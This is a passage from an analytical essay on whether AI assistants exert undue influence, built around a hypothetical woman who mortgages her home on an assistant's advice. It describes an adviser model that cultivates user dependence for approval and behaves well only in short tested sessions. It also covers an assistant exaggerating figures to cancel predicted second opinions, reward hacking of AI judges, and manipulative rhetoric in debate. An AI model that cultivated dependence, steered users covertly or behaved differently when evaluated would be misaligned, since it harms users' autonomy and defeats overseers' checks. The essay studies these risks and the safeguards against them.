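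Another objection is that parents have a great deal of unchecked power over small children, yet nobody thinks children would be better off without parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a relationship can be valuable as a whole without being valuable in every part. Giving children legal rights made their parents' power less arbitrary and family life better. Similarly, ten years of excellent advice may have done the woman far more good than harm, but she could still have been better off if somebody had been able to check the adviser.

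Philosophers who write about online influence sometimes distinguish objections to an interaction from objections to a structure. The first kind concerns what one party did to another, and the injured party can make it on her own behalf. The second concerns how a practice distributes power, knowledge and money across a society. This distinction explains how something can still be wrong with the arrangement in the kindly case, where the assistant treated the woman well every evening and the judge has no interaction to condemn.

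Looking at the structure also reveals effects too small to see in any one case. Suppose ten million people ask the same company's assistant about borrowing, and the company changes its wording so that one in a hundred of them takes a loan they would otherwise have refused. Any given user was almost certainly unaffected, but the company has caused 100,000 loans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Roman republicans distinguished domination by private parties from domination by the state, and this would be the private kind. A judge hearing one woman's case can do little about it, because legislatures, not individual users, are entitled to decide how much influence a company should have over everyone's borrowing.

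### A model of growing reliance

Republicans describe what is wrong with being in somebody's power, but they don't explain how a person comes to be in that position by accepting one harmless answer after another. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this process mathematically. Oberman uses the model to challenge boxing, the old idea in AI safety that an AI system is safe if it can only answer questions, since people are free to ignore the answers. Oberman objects that a person is free to ignore advice in any one exchange, but how much they do ignore it changes over the relationship. For example, a driver asks an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later he still wants to go to the same places, but he follows the directions turn by turn and couldn't work out the route alone.

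The model divides the relationship into rounds, with one message from the adviser in each. Reliance changes from one round to the next by the rule

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t)).

Here ε(t) is reliance in round t, a number from 0 to 1. With probability ε(t) the person does what the message recommends, and otherwise she does what she would have done without it. In each round, a fraction δ of existing reliance fades. Each message builds new reliance with strength η, which acts only on 1 − ε(t), the share of her behaviour that doesn't yet follow the adviser, so growth slows as reliance rises. If reliance is 0.2, η is 0.1 and nothing fades, the next value is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28. If every message builds reliance at the same strength, ε settles at η/(η + δ), which is two thirds when η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05.

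In each round the adviser either answers or cultivates. Answering means giving the most helpful reply available, which in the model builds no reliance, so η is zero. Cultivating means sending something more flattering or engaging but slightly less useful. The adviser's only aim is approval, such as a user's ratings. Cultivating lowers approval by c in that round. But approval also rises with reliance, at a rate α, because someone who already defers to an adviser second-guesses it less and rates the same answer higher. Cultivating now therefore raises approval slightly in every later round.

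Whether the investment pays depends on the adviser's patience, γ, a number between 0 and 1. Approval one round from now counts γ times as much as approval today, approval two rounds from now counts γ² times as much, and so on. Starting from no reliance, one cultivating message raises reliance by η. That is worth αη in the next round and a little less in each round after it, because of fading and discounting. Added up over an endless relationship, the return is

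αηγ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The message pays for itself if this is greater than c, which happens when γ is above the threshold

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

Oberman's main example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, which makes the threshold for γ 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.9, one cultivating message gains the adviser 0.09 and loses it 0.1, so an adviser seeking approval always answers. At γ = 0.95, the message gains 0.19, so the adviser cultivates.

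When nothing fades, the best policy is to cultivate at the start and then stop, because each further message wins less new reliance than the one before. With the same values and a person who begins with no reliance, Oberman's formulas give these results:

| Patience γ | Rounds spent cultivating | Reliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 64 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 229 | 90% |
| 0.999 | 459 | 99% |

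If the woman asked one question a day, 229 rounds would take less than eight months. After that, the adviser would give only its most helpful answers, and an investigator who read the last two years of transcripts would find no cultivation.

If reliance faded by a tenth in each round, γ* would rise to 1, and no adviser could gain by cultivating, however patient. A person who regularly makes decisions without her assistant might get some protection from this fading.

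### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

Now suppose that reliance resets to zero at the end of each session. A cultivating message loses 0.1 when it is sent. At γ = 0.95, a message sent in the first round of a 15-round session gains back 0.097 over the remaining 14 rounds. In a 16-round session, it gains back 0.102 over the remaining 15. So the best policy never cultivates in 15-round sessions, but does in 16-round sessions.

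The adviser has the same goal and abilities in short and long conversations. A company that tested it in conversations of up to 15 rounds would correctly report that it always gave its most helpful answer, and might then release it to people who would talk to it for years.

The switch is sharp, but its immediate effect is small. In a 16-round session, only the first message is worth using for cultivation, and it raises reliance to just 1%. The high figures in the table occur only when the relationship is long and the adviser is patient.

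### Why checking each message misses it

Oberman proves that every message would satisfy a rule against changing anybody's behaviour by more than current reliance allows. An inspector might impose this rule to make the adviser safe, after confirming at launch that people hardly rely on it. But a person follows a message only with probability ε, her current reliance, so no message can change the chance of anything she does by more than ε. The rule therefore doesn't restrict the adviser's messages, and meanwhile ε goes up.

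A fixed limit would not solve the problem, because a message can build the woman's reliance without changing what she does. Suppose she is about to renew her house insurance with the same firm, and the assistant tells her warmly that this is a sensible choice and that she was right to ask. She renews, as she would have done anyway, but she is now slightly more likely to ask the assistant next time and to follow its advice. Oberman also shows that no limit based on reliance at launch can rule out an almost complete loss of control later unless it also accounts for the adviser's patience.

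These results concern checks on how far a message changes behaviour, so they don't show that every check must fail. An investigator could catch the assistant cultivating by rerunning it and finding that it chose the warm wording because such wording brings people back. An inspector could also measure reliance every few months and act when it rose. Oberman leaves safeguards that adapt in this way outside the model.

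### What she can still count on

Oberman measures a person's power by what she can secure for herself whatever the adviser says. In the simplest version of the model, she chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy alternative worth nothing. Left alone, she always does the hard task. If her reliance is 47% and the adviser always recommends the easy alternative, she gets an average of 0.53 a round, which is the most she can be sure of getting.

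With an adviser that always recommends the hard task instead, she gets the full 1 every round, as she would with no adviser. But she can still count on only 0.53, because she couldn't resist if the recommendations changed. Oberman writes, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee." The example puts numbers on the idea of the kindly master, which Oberman credits to Pettit.

Oberman also has a broader index of how much worse off a person has become, which credits an adviser for actual help. This index is zero for the kind adviser. The two measures differ on whether she has lost anything, as republicans and their critics do.

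### A cap on reliance and a memory reset

One safeguard in the model is a cap on reliance that nothing in the conversation can change. Oberman doesn't say how to enforce it, but a service could, for example, refuse to advise on more than a certain share of a user's decisions. With a cap of 10%, the person choosing between the hard task and the easy one can always count on at least 0.9 a round.

The protection is weaker where decisions have lasting effects. If the cap is ε̄ and we discount the person's future by the same γ, then by Oberman's general result, reliance can reduce the value she could otherwise secure by at most ε̄/(1 − γ)². The total value at stake is at most 1/(1 − γ), so this bound is informative only if the cap is below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, the cap would have to be below 5%, which would leave very little of an adviser's usefulness.

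A cap also can't undo what has already happened. An adviser might urge the same harmful, irreversible step in every round, such as selling the house for far too little. If reliance is held at 5%, the chance that the person has taken the step rises from 5% after one round to 64% after twenty. Unless the cap is very low, the adviser still gains by cultivating reliance until it reaches the cap.

The other safeguard is a reset, which wipes the adviser's memory at fixed intervals and returns reliance to some starting level. If the intervals are short enough, as in the 15-round case, cultivating reliance never has time to benefit the adviser, so the incentive disappears. But the adviser would still be able to do it. If it did, and each message built reliance at a strength of 0.05, reliance could reach 51% by the last round of a 15-round session.

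The more serious weakness is that the woman still remembers the assistant after its memory is wiped. Oberman allows for this by letting the starting level after a reset be high for a trusting user. Someone who has followed an assistant's advice for three years will probably keep following it after a reset. The advice may also be worse, since it would no longer take into account that she finds it hard to refuse her son. Oberman accepts that both safeguards have drawbacks of this kind, because a cap limits good influence along with bad, and a reset ends a continuity that benefits people. Neither safeguard restores a skill she has lost through disuse.

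### What the model leaves out

The person in the model either obeys a message or ignores it, without drawing any inferences from it. A real driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. If the assistant recommends a smaller loan, the woman might infer that it doubts her son's business and decide not to lend at all. Oberman shows that someone who can reason this way can do at least as well for herself as the person in the model, so the model may overstate her loss. If she relies on the assistant completely, the difference disappears, because she never acts on her own conclusions.

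The model also assumes that what she wants stays fixed, so it cannot represent an assistant that leads her over ten years to care less about her independence. Such a change is one of the main things people fear from manipulation, and a person whose wishes had moved towards her adviser's recommendations would probably feel no loss. Oberman leaves this problem to future work.

For the mortgage case, the most important simplification is that reliance grows only through cultivation and never because the advice is good. Oberman chose this to get results that hold however good or bad the advice is. But the woman may have stopped checking because the assistant was nearly always right, which can be a sensible reason to stop. If so, a judge would find high reliance and no cultivating messages. She could count on just as little if the assistant changed, but nobody would have set out to cause that.

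A single number is a crude description of reliance too, since she might follow the assistant's advice on boilers but overrule it about her son. Nobody has measured α, c, η or δ for a real assistant, so the figures of 15 and 16 rounds only illustrate how a threshold works and are not recommendations for how long a session should last.

### Persistence and the capability gap

Oberman concludes that "the dangerous capability is not intelligence; it is persistence." The equations do not require the adviser to be cleverer than the person it advises. The adviser needs only to stay in the relationship, gain from being trusted, and have an easy way to build trust. Superior prediction also did not explain the influence in the cases of the retired teacher and the nun.

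The conclusion goes a little too far, because intelligence can make persistence more productive. An adviser that predicts a person well may find messages that build her reliance faster. If η doubles to 0.02 in Oberman's example, γ* falls from 0.909 to 0.833, and cultivation becomes worthwhile in sessions of 7 rounds instead of 16. A better predictor might also find flattery that sacrifices less usefulness, which would lower c. So the capability gap speeds up a process that can happen without it.

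This counts against verdict (a) in two ways. The verdict condemns each answer, but in the model a single answer has almost no effect and the loss comes from the series. The model also suggests that a modestly capable adviser with a long memory can gain more control than a brilliant one that meets each person once. The persuasion experiments suggest that a brilliant adviser might still talk someone into a bad decision in one sitting, but that is a different danger. In the mortgage case, the judge would learn more from how long the woman has used the assistant, how often she overrules it and what its training rewarded than from any measure of how clever it is.

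If the assistant does cultivate the woman's dependence, part of the wrong may be manipulation after all. An assistant that gives her a less useful answer so that she will rely on it more is choosing its words for their effect on her, which is manipulative under several accounts of manipulation. Each message may be trivial, like the warm remark about insurance. The judge would then be looking at a loss of control serious enough to justify a complaint, along with hundreds of manipulative acts too small to justify one individually.

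### Evidence from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often people hand their judgment to an AI system. The team, from the AI company Anthropic and two other institutions, studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the team had AI models read the conversations. A small model screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one step of a human's.

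The ratings covered whether a conversation might disempower someone by distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her value judgments with the assistant's, or leading her to act against her own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor has this potential with every patient because she controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, but whether she disempowers any of them depends on how she uses that power.

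Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations on personal subjects. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of all use.

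Some of the conversations resemble the woman's. Users repeatedly asked what to do or say, received complete scripts, and called them perfect. Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers, and financial decisions also came up often. In the 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence, some users asked whether to shower or eat first, and about a quarter seemed to have no working support from other people.

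The team also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. These users often acted on the belief, and most expressed no regret. In 0.018%, the user had acted in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Typically, they had sent a message the assistant drafted and then said something like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice don't always go back to tell the adviser.

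In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment more often than average. Ratings stayed high where users had apparently come to believe something false, but fell well below average where users had acted against their values, often with signs of regret. So ratings seem to reveal a problem only once the user has noticed it.

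This gives limited support to Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance. The study shows that people approve of conversations in which they hand over their judgment, but it doesn't show that relying on an assistant makes them rate the same answer higher. The incentive also didn't pass directly into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores an assistant's answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones.

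In the rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but the increase was gradual, and the people who choose to leave ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

The study's main limitation for understanding relationships is that it examined each conversation separately, so it could not track whether someone who once checked all the advice she received stopped checking any of it over the years. A rate per conversation is also a poor measure of how many people are affected. If conversations with the potential to severely distort beliefs were spread evenly among users, someone who had one conversation a day for three years would more likely than not have at least one such conversation. But these conversations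 are probably concentrated among far fewer people, who have them repeatedly.

The study and the model also differ on what counts as a loss. Sharma and colleagues are concerned with outcomes, and say that a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation hasn't been disempowered. Oberman's driver, who can't find the way without the assistant, has lost something even if he always arrives. The woman who gets excellent advice for ten years and can no longer manage without it falls between these views. Sharma and colleagues would count the loss of a skill as disempowerment if she needed it to see her situation accurately or to act on her own values, and the ability to weigh a decision about her own house may well be such a skill. If she has kept that ability, the mortgage advice can turn out well and give her no cause for complaint, but she still has reason to ask who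 could change the assistant tomorrow.

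## What could clear the adviser

Suppose a judge presumes that the assistant's influence was undue, because the woman trusted it with everything and mortgaged her only home on its advice. The company behind the assistant then has to show that she decided freely. It could point to a solicitor who advised her, another AI system that agreed, a record of how the assistant chose its words, or her own consent and later approval. All of these can help clear a human adviser. But an adviser that predicts people very well may also be able to predict the solicitor's advice and what the woman will approve.

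### A solicitor in a separate room

In *Etridge*, the House of Lords set out what a bank should do when a wife offers her home as security for her husband's debts:

1. The bank writes to the wife herself. It tells her that it will need written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, and that she will then be unable to deny that the documents bind her. She chooses the solicitor.
2. The bank sends the solicitor the financial facts, including the purpose and terms of the loan and what the husband already owes. If it suspects that he has misled or pressured her, it must say so.
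3. The solicitor meets her face to face without her husband. He explains in plain language what the documents are and what could happen if she signs, including losing her home and going bankrupt. He tells her that the decision is hers alone, and asks whether she wants him to negotiate, perhaps for a limit on what she could owe.
4. If she agrees, he confirms to the bank in writing that he has explained all this.

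Courts had already applied the same principle outside marriage, to a junior employee who gave an unlimited guarantee of her employer's overdraft and put up her flat as security. So a lender might well have to take these steps for a mother too.

The solicitor does not have to approve of the loan. Lord Nicholls relied on *Coomber v Coomber* (1911), in which Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton required the adviser to be "free from any taint of the relationship" and to make the consequences clear, but not to approve of the transaction. A solicitor who thinks the loan unwise should say why, and the wife may sign anyway. He should refuse to act only if someone is obviously doing her a grievous wrong. The Court of Appeal had wanted the solicitor to satisfy himself that the wife was free from improper influence. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far, because solicitors are poorly equipped to find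 this out and many wives would resent the questions.

A bank that follows these steps can normally enforce the mortgage even if the husband bullied his wife. The steps don't clear the husband, because, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, people can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's influence. The court has to decide from all the evidence whether the advice had an "emancipating effect".

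Independent legal advice may often fail to protect the person advised. In the Etridge appeals, counsel for the wives argued that the advice was usually so perfunctory that the system was a charade. Lord Nicholls did not go that far, but he called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. Auchmuty (2010), writing as an imaginary dissenting judge in *Judgment*, describes how Mrs Etridge's solicitor obtained her signature without explaining anything, then told the bank he had given her an explanation. A court later found the solicitors negligent but awarded her only nominal damages because she would have signed even after proper advice. That could mean she had made up her own mind, or that her husband's influence was too strong for any solicitor to overcome.

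A solicitor can explain a mortgage even when the capability gap is very large. He doesn't need to understand the assistant's forecast of the son's business to tell the woman that the lender could sell her house. His explanation would address the problem in the retired teacher's case, where nobody had told him how much he was giving away, but it would not show that the woman was deciding independently.

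The assistant is also harder to keep out of the room than a husband, because it is on her phone. It can talk to her the night before the meeting and again on the way home. If it tells her, truthfully, that lenders require solicitors to give these warnings to everyone in her position, she may listen politely to each one and discount it. For the meeting to count as evidence of a free decision, she would need some time away from the assistant before she signs. The judge would also want to know whether she ever seriously considered refusing.

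### When the adviser can predict the second opinion

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who knows the client may also consult someone else. The client averages her own first estimate with the figures she hears, giving more weight to the sources she trusts more. The adviser can predict what the other source will say, but may not know whether she will consult it. The adviser chooses the figure that will bring her final estimate as close as possible to a target.

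Suppose the woman thinks her son's business has a 50% chance of surviving, and the assistant wants to raise her estimate to 60%. A second adviser would say 45%. If she gives equal weight to each figure, the model implies the following.

| Chance that she asks the second adviser | Figure the assistant gives | Her final estimate if she doesn't ask | Her final estimate if she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
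| 0% | 70% | 60% | – |
| 50% | 75% | 62% | 57% |
| 100% | 85% | – | 60% |

When the assistant knows that she will ask for a second opinion, it exaggerates enough to cancel that opinion, and she ends up exactly at its target. It misses only when it is unsure whether she will ask. In the general formula, its expected loss is proportional to p(1 − p) divided by a positive term, where p is the chance that she asks, so the loss is zero when p is 0 or 1. Liu and Sinchaisri also show that the adviser does worse when it can only partly predict the other source.

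This is a problem for the *Etridge* procedure, because a solicitor's standard warning is compulsory and easy to predict. An unannounced check, or an outsider whose views the assistant cannot know, would protect her better.

The woman in the model is more trusting than most people, who would probably ask why one adviser said 85% and the other 45%. An honest assistant that believed the figure was 60% couldn't tell her 85%, though it could have a smaller effect through emphasis. The averaging is fairly realistic, however. In one experiment, 69 people making forecasts about city services gave weight to both AI advisers and kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess. Offsetting another source can also be well meant. In the same experiment, a fixed rule that offset the second adviser's errors brought people's final forecasts closer to the truth on average, but this was still steering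 because the figure was set for its effect on them.

### Whether another AI is independent

If neither her solicitor nor her sister can check the assistant's forecast, the woman could ask a different company's AI. This will help her less if the two systems make the same mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were later known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The paper suggests that the models may have learned from much the same internet text and picked up similar habits from similar training on human feedback, and that their designs have a lot in common.

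A standard formula shows how much such correlation matters. If n equally good forecasts have errors that correlate at ρ, their average is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. For two advisers with a correlation of 0.78, this comes to about 1.1, so the second one adds about a tenth of what an independent adviser would. Copies of one model do worse still for their number. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. When the ten traded in a market, they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that a single copy managed alone.

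The correlations probably overstate how much the models share faults. If two excellent forecasters each give a business a 70% chance of succeeding and it fails, they miss by the same amount although neither made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one assumes independent models would do. But choosing more accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to make similar mistakes. A judge should therefore give little weight to a second AI's agreement with the assistant. The company has much better evidence if the second AI disagreed and the woman took its objection seriously.

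### One adviser or two opposed ones

She could ask another AI to argue against the first instead of asking for its opinion. AI safety researchers proposed this method in 2018 and called it debate. Two equally capable systems defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides between them. The hope is that a false claim will be easier to expose than to defend.

Early experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 were less accurate with the single adviser than with debate, and human judges often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a 2024 finding by Akbir Khan and colleagues that as the single adviser got stronger, judges agreed with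 it more often and became less accurate.

Two later studies tested people. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific developments, with 507 human judges across all their experiments.

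| Study | Who advised the judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two opposed advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposed advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |

In both studies, people improved after hearing two sides but not after hearing one. The later result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would have scored 50% and the debate group started well below that. Combining the votes of several people who had read a debate raised accuracy further, to 62.5%. Letting them discuss the debate before voting made no difference.

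The single advisers had to defend the wrong answer about half the time, which a decent assistant would not do. We can estimate how much this matters from the figures Rahman and colleagues report. People who began with the right answer kept it 90% of the time if the adviser was right, but only 49% if it was wrong. People who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one 75% of the time if the adviser was right and 19% if it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right about 70% of the time would leave them as accurate as the debate did, and one that was always right would raise their accuracy to about 84%. So hearing an opponent helps most when the adviser may be wrong or disloyal, and the woman's judge doesn't yet know whether the assistant was either.

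Debate is itself vulnerable to manipulation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved 369 human judges' verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side using it.

Results are mixed when the judge is an AI. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI propose an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticise it. The critic helped a weaker AI judge in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage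 and made the judge less likely to check anything. In one of these, the share of correct verdicts that the judge had worked out for itself fell from at least 67% to at most 31%.

A single criticism produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing. In a preliminary test on the coding problems, a second one-sided adviser helped the judge less than a critic did. This suggests the woman would gain little by asking two assistants what she should do. She should instead ask the second one what is wrong with the first one's recommendation, and then check a point or two herself.

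Opposition may also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the team added a critic, the judge stayed reliable for longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%. The critic needed a word limit because without one it learned to win by writing at length.

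The gap between these judges and the systems they judged was small compared with the gap between a person and a superhuman adviser. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates what happens as the gap grows, measuring it on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91% against the weaker player. At a general capability gap of that size, the paper estimates that oversight through debate succeeds 51.7% of the time, and less often with stronger systems. None of the other three methods tested succeeded more than 13.5% of the time. A company could hardly clear its assistant by relying on a safeguard that fails about half the time.

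Besides, these experiments used questions with right answers. Two AI systems can usefully argue about whether the son's customers will pay on time, but they can't settle how much risk a mother should take for her son. A critic that tried to talk her out of caring about him so much would be a new source of influence.

### Whether the adviser could say what it was doing

The company might argue instead that the assistant had nothing to hide. Breakey's sunlight test helps a judge assess this defence. The judge first establishes why the assistant chose its words, then imagines it telling the woman the reason before she decides, and asks whether the words would still have worked. The assistant would pass if it could say "I'm starting with the house because people tend to skim whatever comes last", but fail if it had to say "I'm starting with the order book because then you'll sign".

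Developers have written similar ideas into their rules. According to Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude, published in January 2026, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has listed human agency among its five main values since October 2026. Such documents give a judge a standard the company has publicly committed to. They are weak evidence of what an assistant did on a particular occasion, since training may not have produced the behaviour the company wanted.

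An adviser's comfort with disclosing its influence is also a weaker test than it sounds, because it depends on the adviser's own standards. An assistant that was sure the mortgage would make the woman happy might willingly admit to pushing her towards it. A better test is whether the influence would still work once she knew about it, and whether she could use what she learned.

A very capable adviser may fail on the second point even if it is completely candid. Suppose it chose its wording based on thousands of small patterns in her past messages. It could list them all, but that wouldn't help her correct for them. Or it could say "I thought you would find this clearer", which she could understand but not check. It would also choose how to phrase the explanation, and could predict how she would take it. A useful disclosure would give her something to do, such as reading the same facts in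 the opposite order.

The company could test whether its influence depends on people not knowing about it by showing a plain explanation of that influence to half of a large group of similar users, then comparing the two halves' decisions. If 62% of those who saw nothing and 60% of those who saw the explanation took the loan, the influence didn't depend much on ignorance. If the second figure were 35%, it probably did. But any notice about influence may make people suspicious, so the company should also measure how such a notice affects users whose assistant had not steered them.

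Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, show how much a good disclosure can achieve. They had 488 people ask for advice from an AI that was secretly trying to persuade them of something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. About half saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each reply that used a manipulative tactic carried a label, which users could open to see the exact phrase, how it might be affecting them, and what hidden aim it might serve.

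People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale without the tool, and 3.3 points with it. The tool protected people far better than noticing personalisation does, probably because it revealed the AI's aim. But it lowered people's opinion of the AI's ethics more than it lowered their intention to act on the advice, and about 40% of their messages still showed no resistance.

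The tool had an advantage the woman would not have, because its labels came from the AI's own plan. The researchers had made the AI choose a tactic before writing each reply. When two of them tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. An assistant that acquired its habits in training may have no such plan. The study also never tested the tool with an honest adviser, so it can't show whether such warnings would make people reject good advice too.

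### Approval before and after

The woman may tell the court that she is glad she took the mortgage and has no complaint about the assistant. A judge should respect her wishes about whether to pursue the case, but her approval is poor evidence that she chose freely, because the same influence may have produced both the decision and the approval.

Suppose 90% of users who received fair advice later say they are glad they followed it, and 85% of users whom the assistant steered say the same. If a judge initially thought there was a 50% chance that the assistant had steered the woman, learning that she was glad would lower it only to 49%. Learning that she regretted following the advice would raise it to 60%. These figures are invented but may not be far-fetched, since in the study of real conversations with Claude, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated those conversations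 highly.

Her approval would mean more after three months without the assistant, once she knew why it had chosen its words and what it had left out. If only half of the steered users were still glad by then, and the users who were not steered had not changed their minds, her approval would lower the probability that she was steered to 36%. English law makes a similar distinction. Someone who confirms a transaction after the influence has ended can lose the right to undo it, and so can someone who, like Miss Allcard, waits too long to sue. But three months would not restore values that the assistant had changed over ten years. An assistant that could predict her well enough might also recommend only what it could later bring her to approve of.

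Consent in advance avoids some of these problems if the user agrees to be influenced toward a goal she has chosen. A clause in the terms of use saying that the assistant may influence her is not enough, because she can't meaningfully agree to that without knowing the methods or the decisions they will affect. A man who wants to stop smoking might tell his assistant to use every trick it can whenever he asks where to buy cigarettes. He has chosen the goal, knows roughly what to expect, and can tell whether it is working. His consent would not cover the same tricks if the assistant used them to make him change banks.

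For large decisions, agreeing to a procedure would be more useful to her. In the first weeks, before she relies on the assistant much, she could decide that it must not discuss any loan above £20,000 in the fortnight before she signs. She could name someone it must tell her to consult, ask for critics chosen at random from several companies, and have it keep a record that an investigator can read. She should need another person's agreement to cancel any of this, because otherwise the assistant might talk her out of it.

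The date of her consent matters, because if she accepts these rules in the eighth year at the assistant's suggestion, a judge has to ask whether it suggested them because it could already satisfy them. Old rules can also go out of date, so she would do well to review them every year or two with someone other than the assistant.

### Two mortgages

Suppose she mortgages the house for the full amount her son wants. She has followed the assistant's advice for years, and it recommended the loan without telling her anything false.

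In one version, she told the assistant in the first month to stay out of the last two weeks of any large financial decision, and it does. The lender writes to her, and she picks a solicitor from a list her sister gives her. He sees her alone, tells her he thinks the loan is a mistake, and explains that she could be renting at 70. She asks another company's AI to attack the recommendation without saying that it came from the assistant. The AI points out that one customer accounts for half of her son's orders. She rings her son, delays signing until he has shown her a new contract, and gets the lender to agree that she will never owe more than the value of the house. The assistant's maker produces its records and lets an investigator rerun the assistant with her history altered. The assistant presents the same facts in the same order whichever way she leans, because users understand the loan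 better that way.

A judge could clear the assistant here. The solicitor's disapproval helps the company because it shows that she heard a serious case against the loan from somebody the assistant hadn't chosen. The new contract and the limit on her debt are even better evidence, because she changed the plan after thinking for herself. The judge could clear the assistant without agreeing with her decision, even though she might still lose the house.

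The other version has just as much paperwork. The assistant recommends a solicitor whose advice it can predict from his website and reviews. The night before the meeting, it tells her that solicitors warn everyone and that a mother's reasons rarely fit on their forms. The solicitor explains the documents properly, and she nods. A second assistant, built by another company on the same underlying model, agrees that the loan is reasonable. Under the terms of use, the service may personalise its advice. When she asks why the assistant started with the order book, it gives her an accurate technical explanation that she can't follow. She signs the next morning, and a year later she tells the judge that she is delighted.

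The investigator's reruns show that the assistant puts first whichever fact will make her sign. On that evidence, it steered her, and the company has produced nothing to show that she decided independently anyway. The solicitor helped her understand what she was signing, but the assistant had already weakened the effect of his warning. The second assistant was too similar to the first, and her delight would be expected whether or not she had chosen freely. If the company had refused to allow the reruns, the judge could not have been as confident that the assistant steered her, but should still have declined to clear it. These conclusions would hold even if her son had already repaid the loan.
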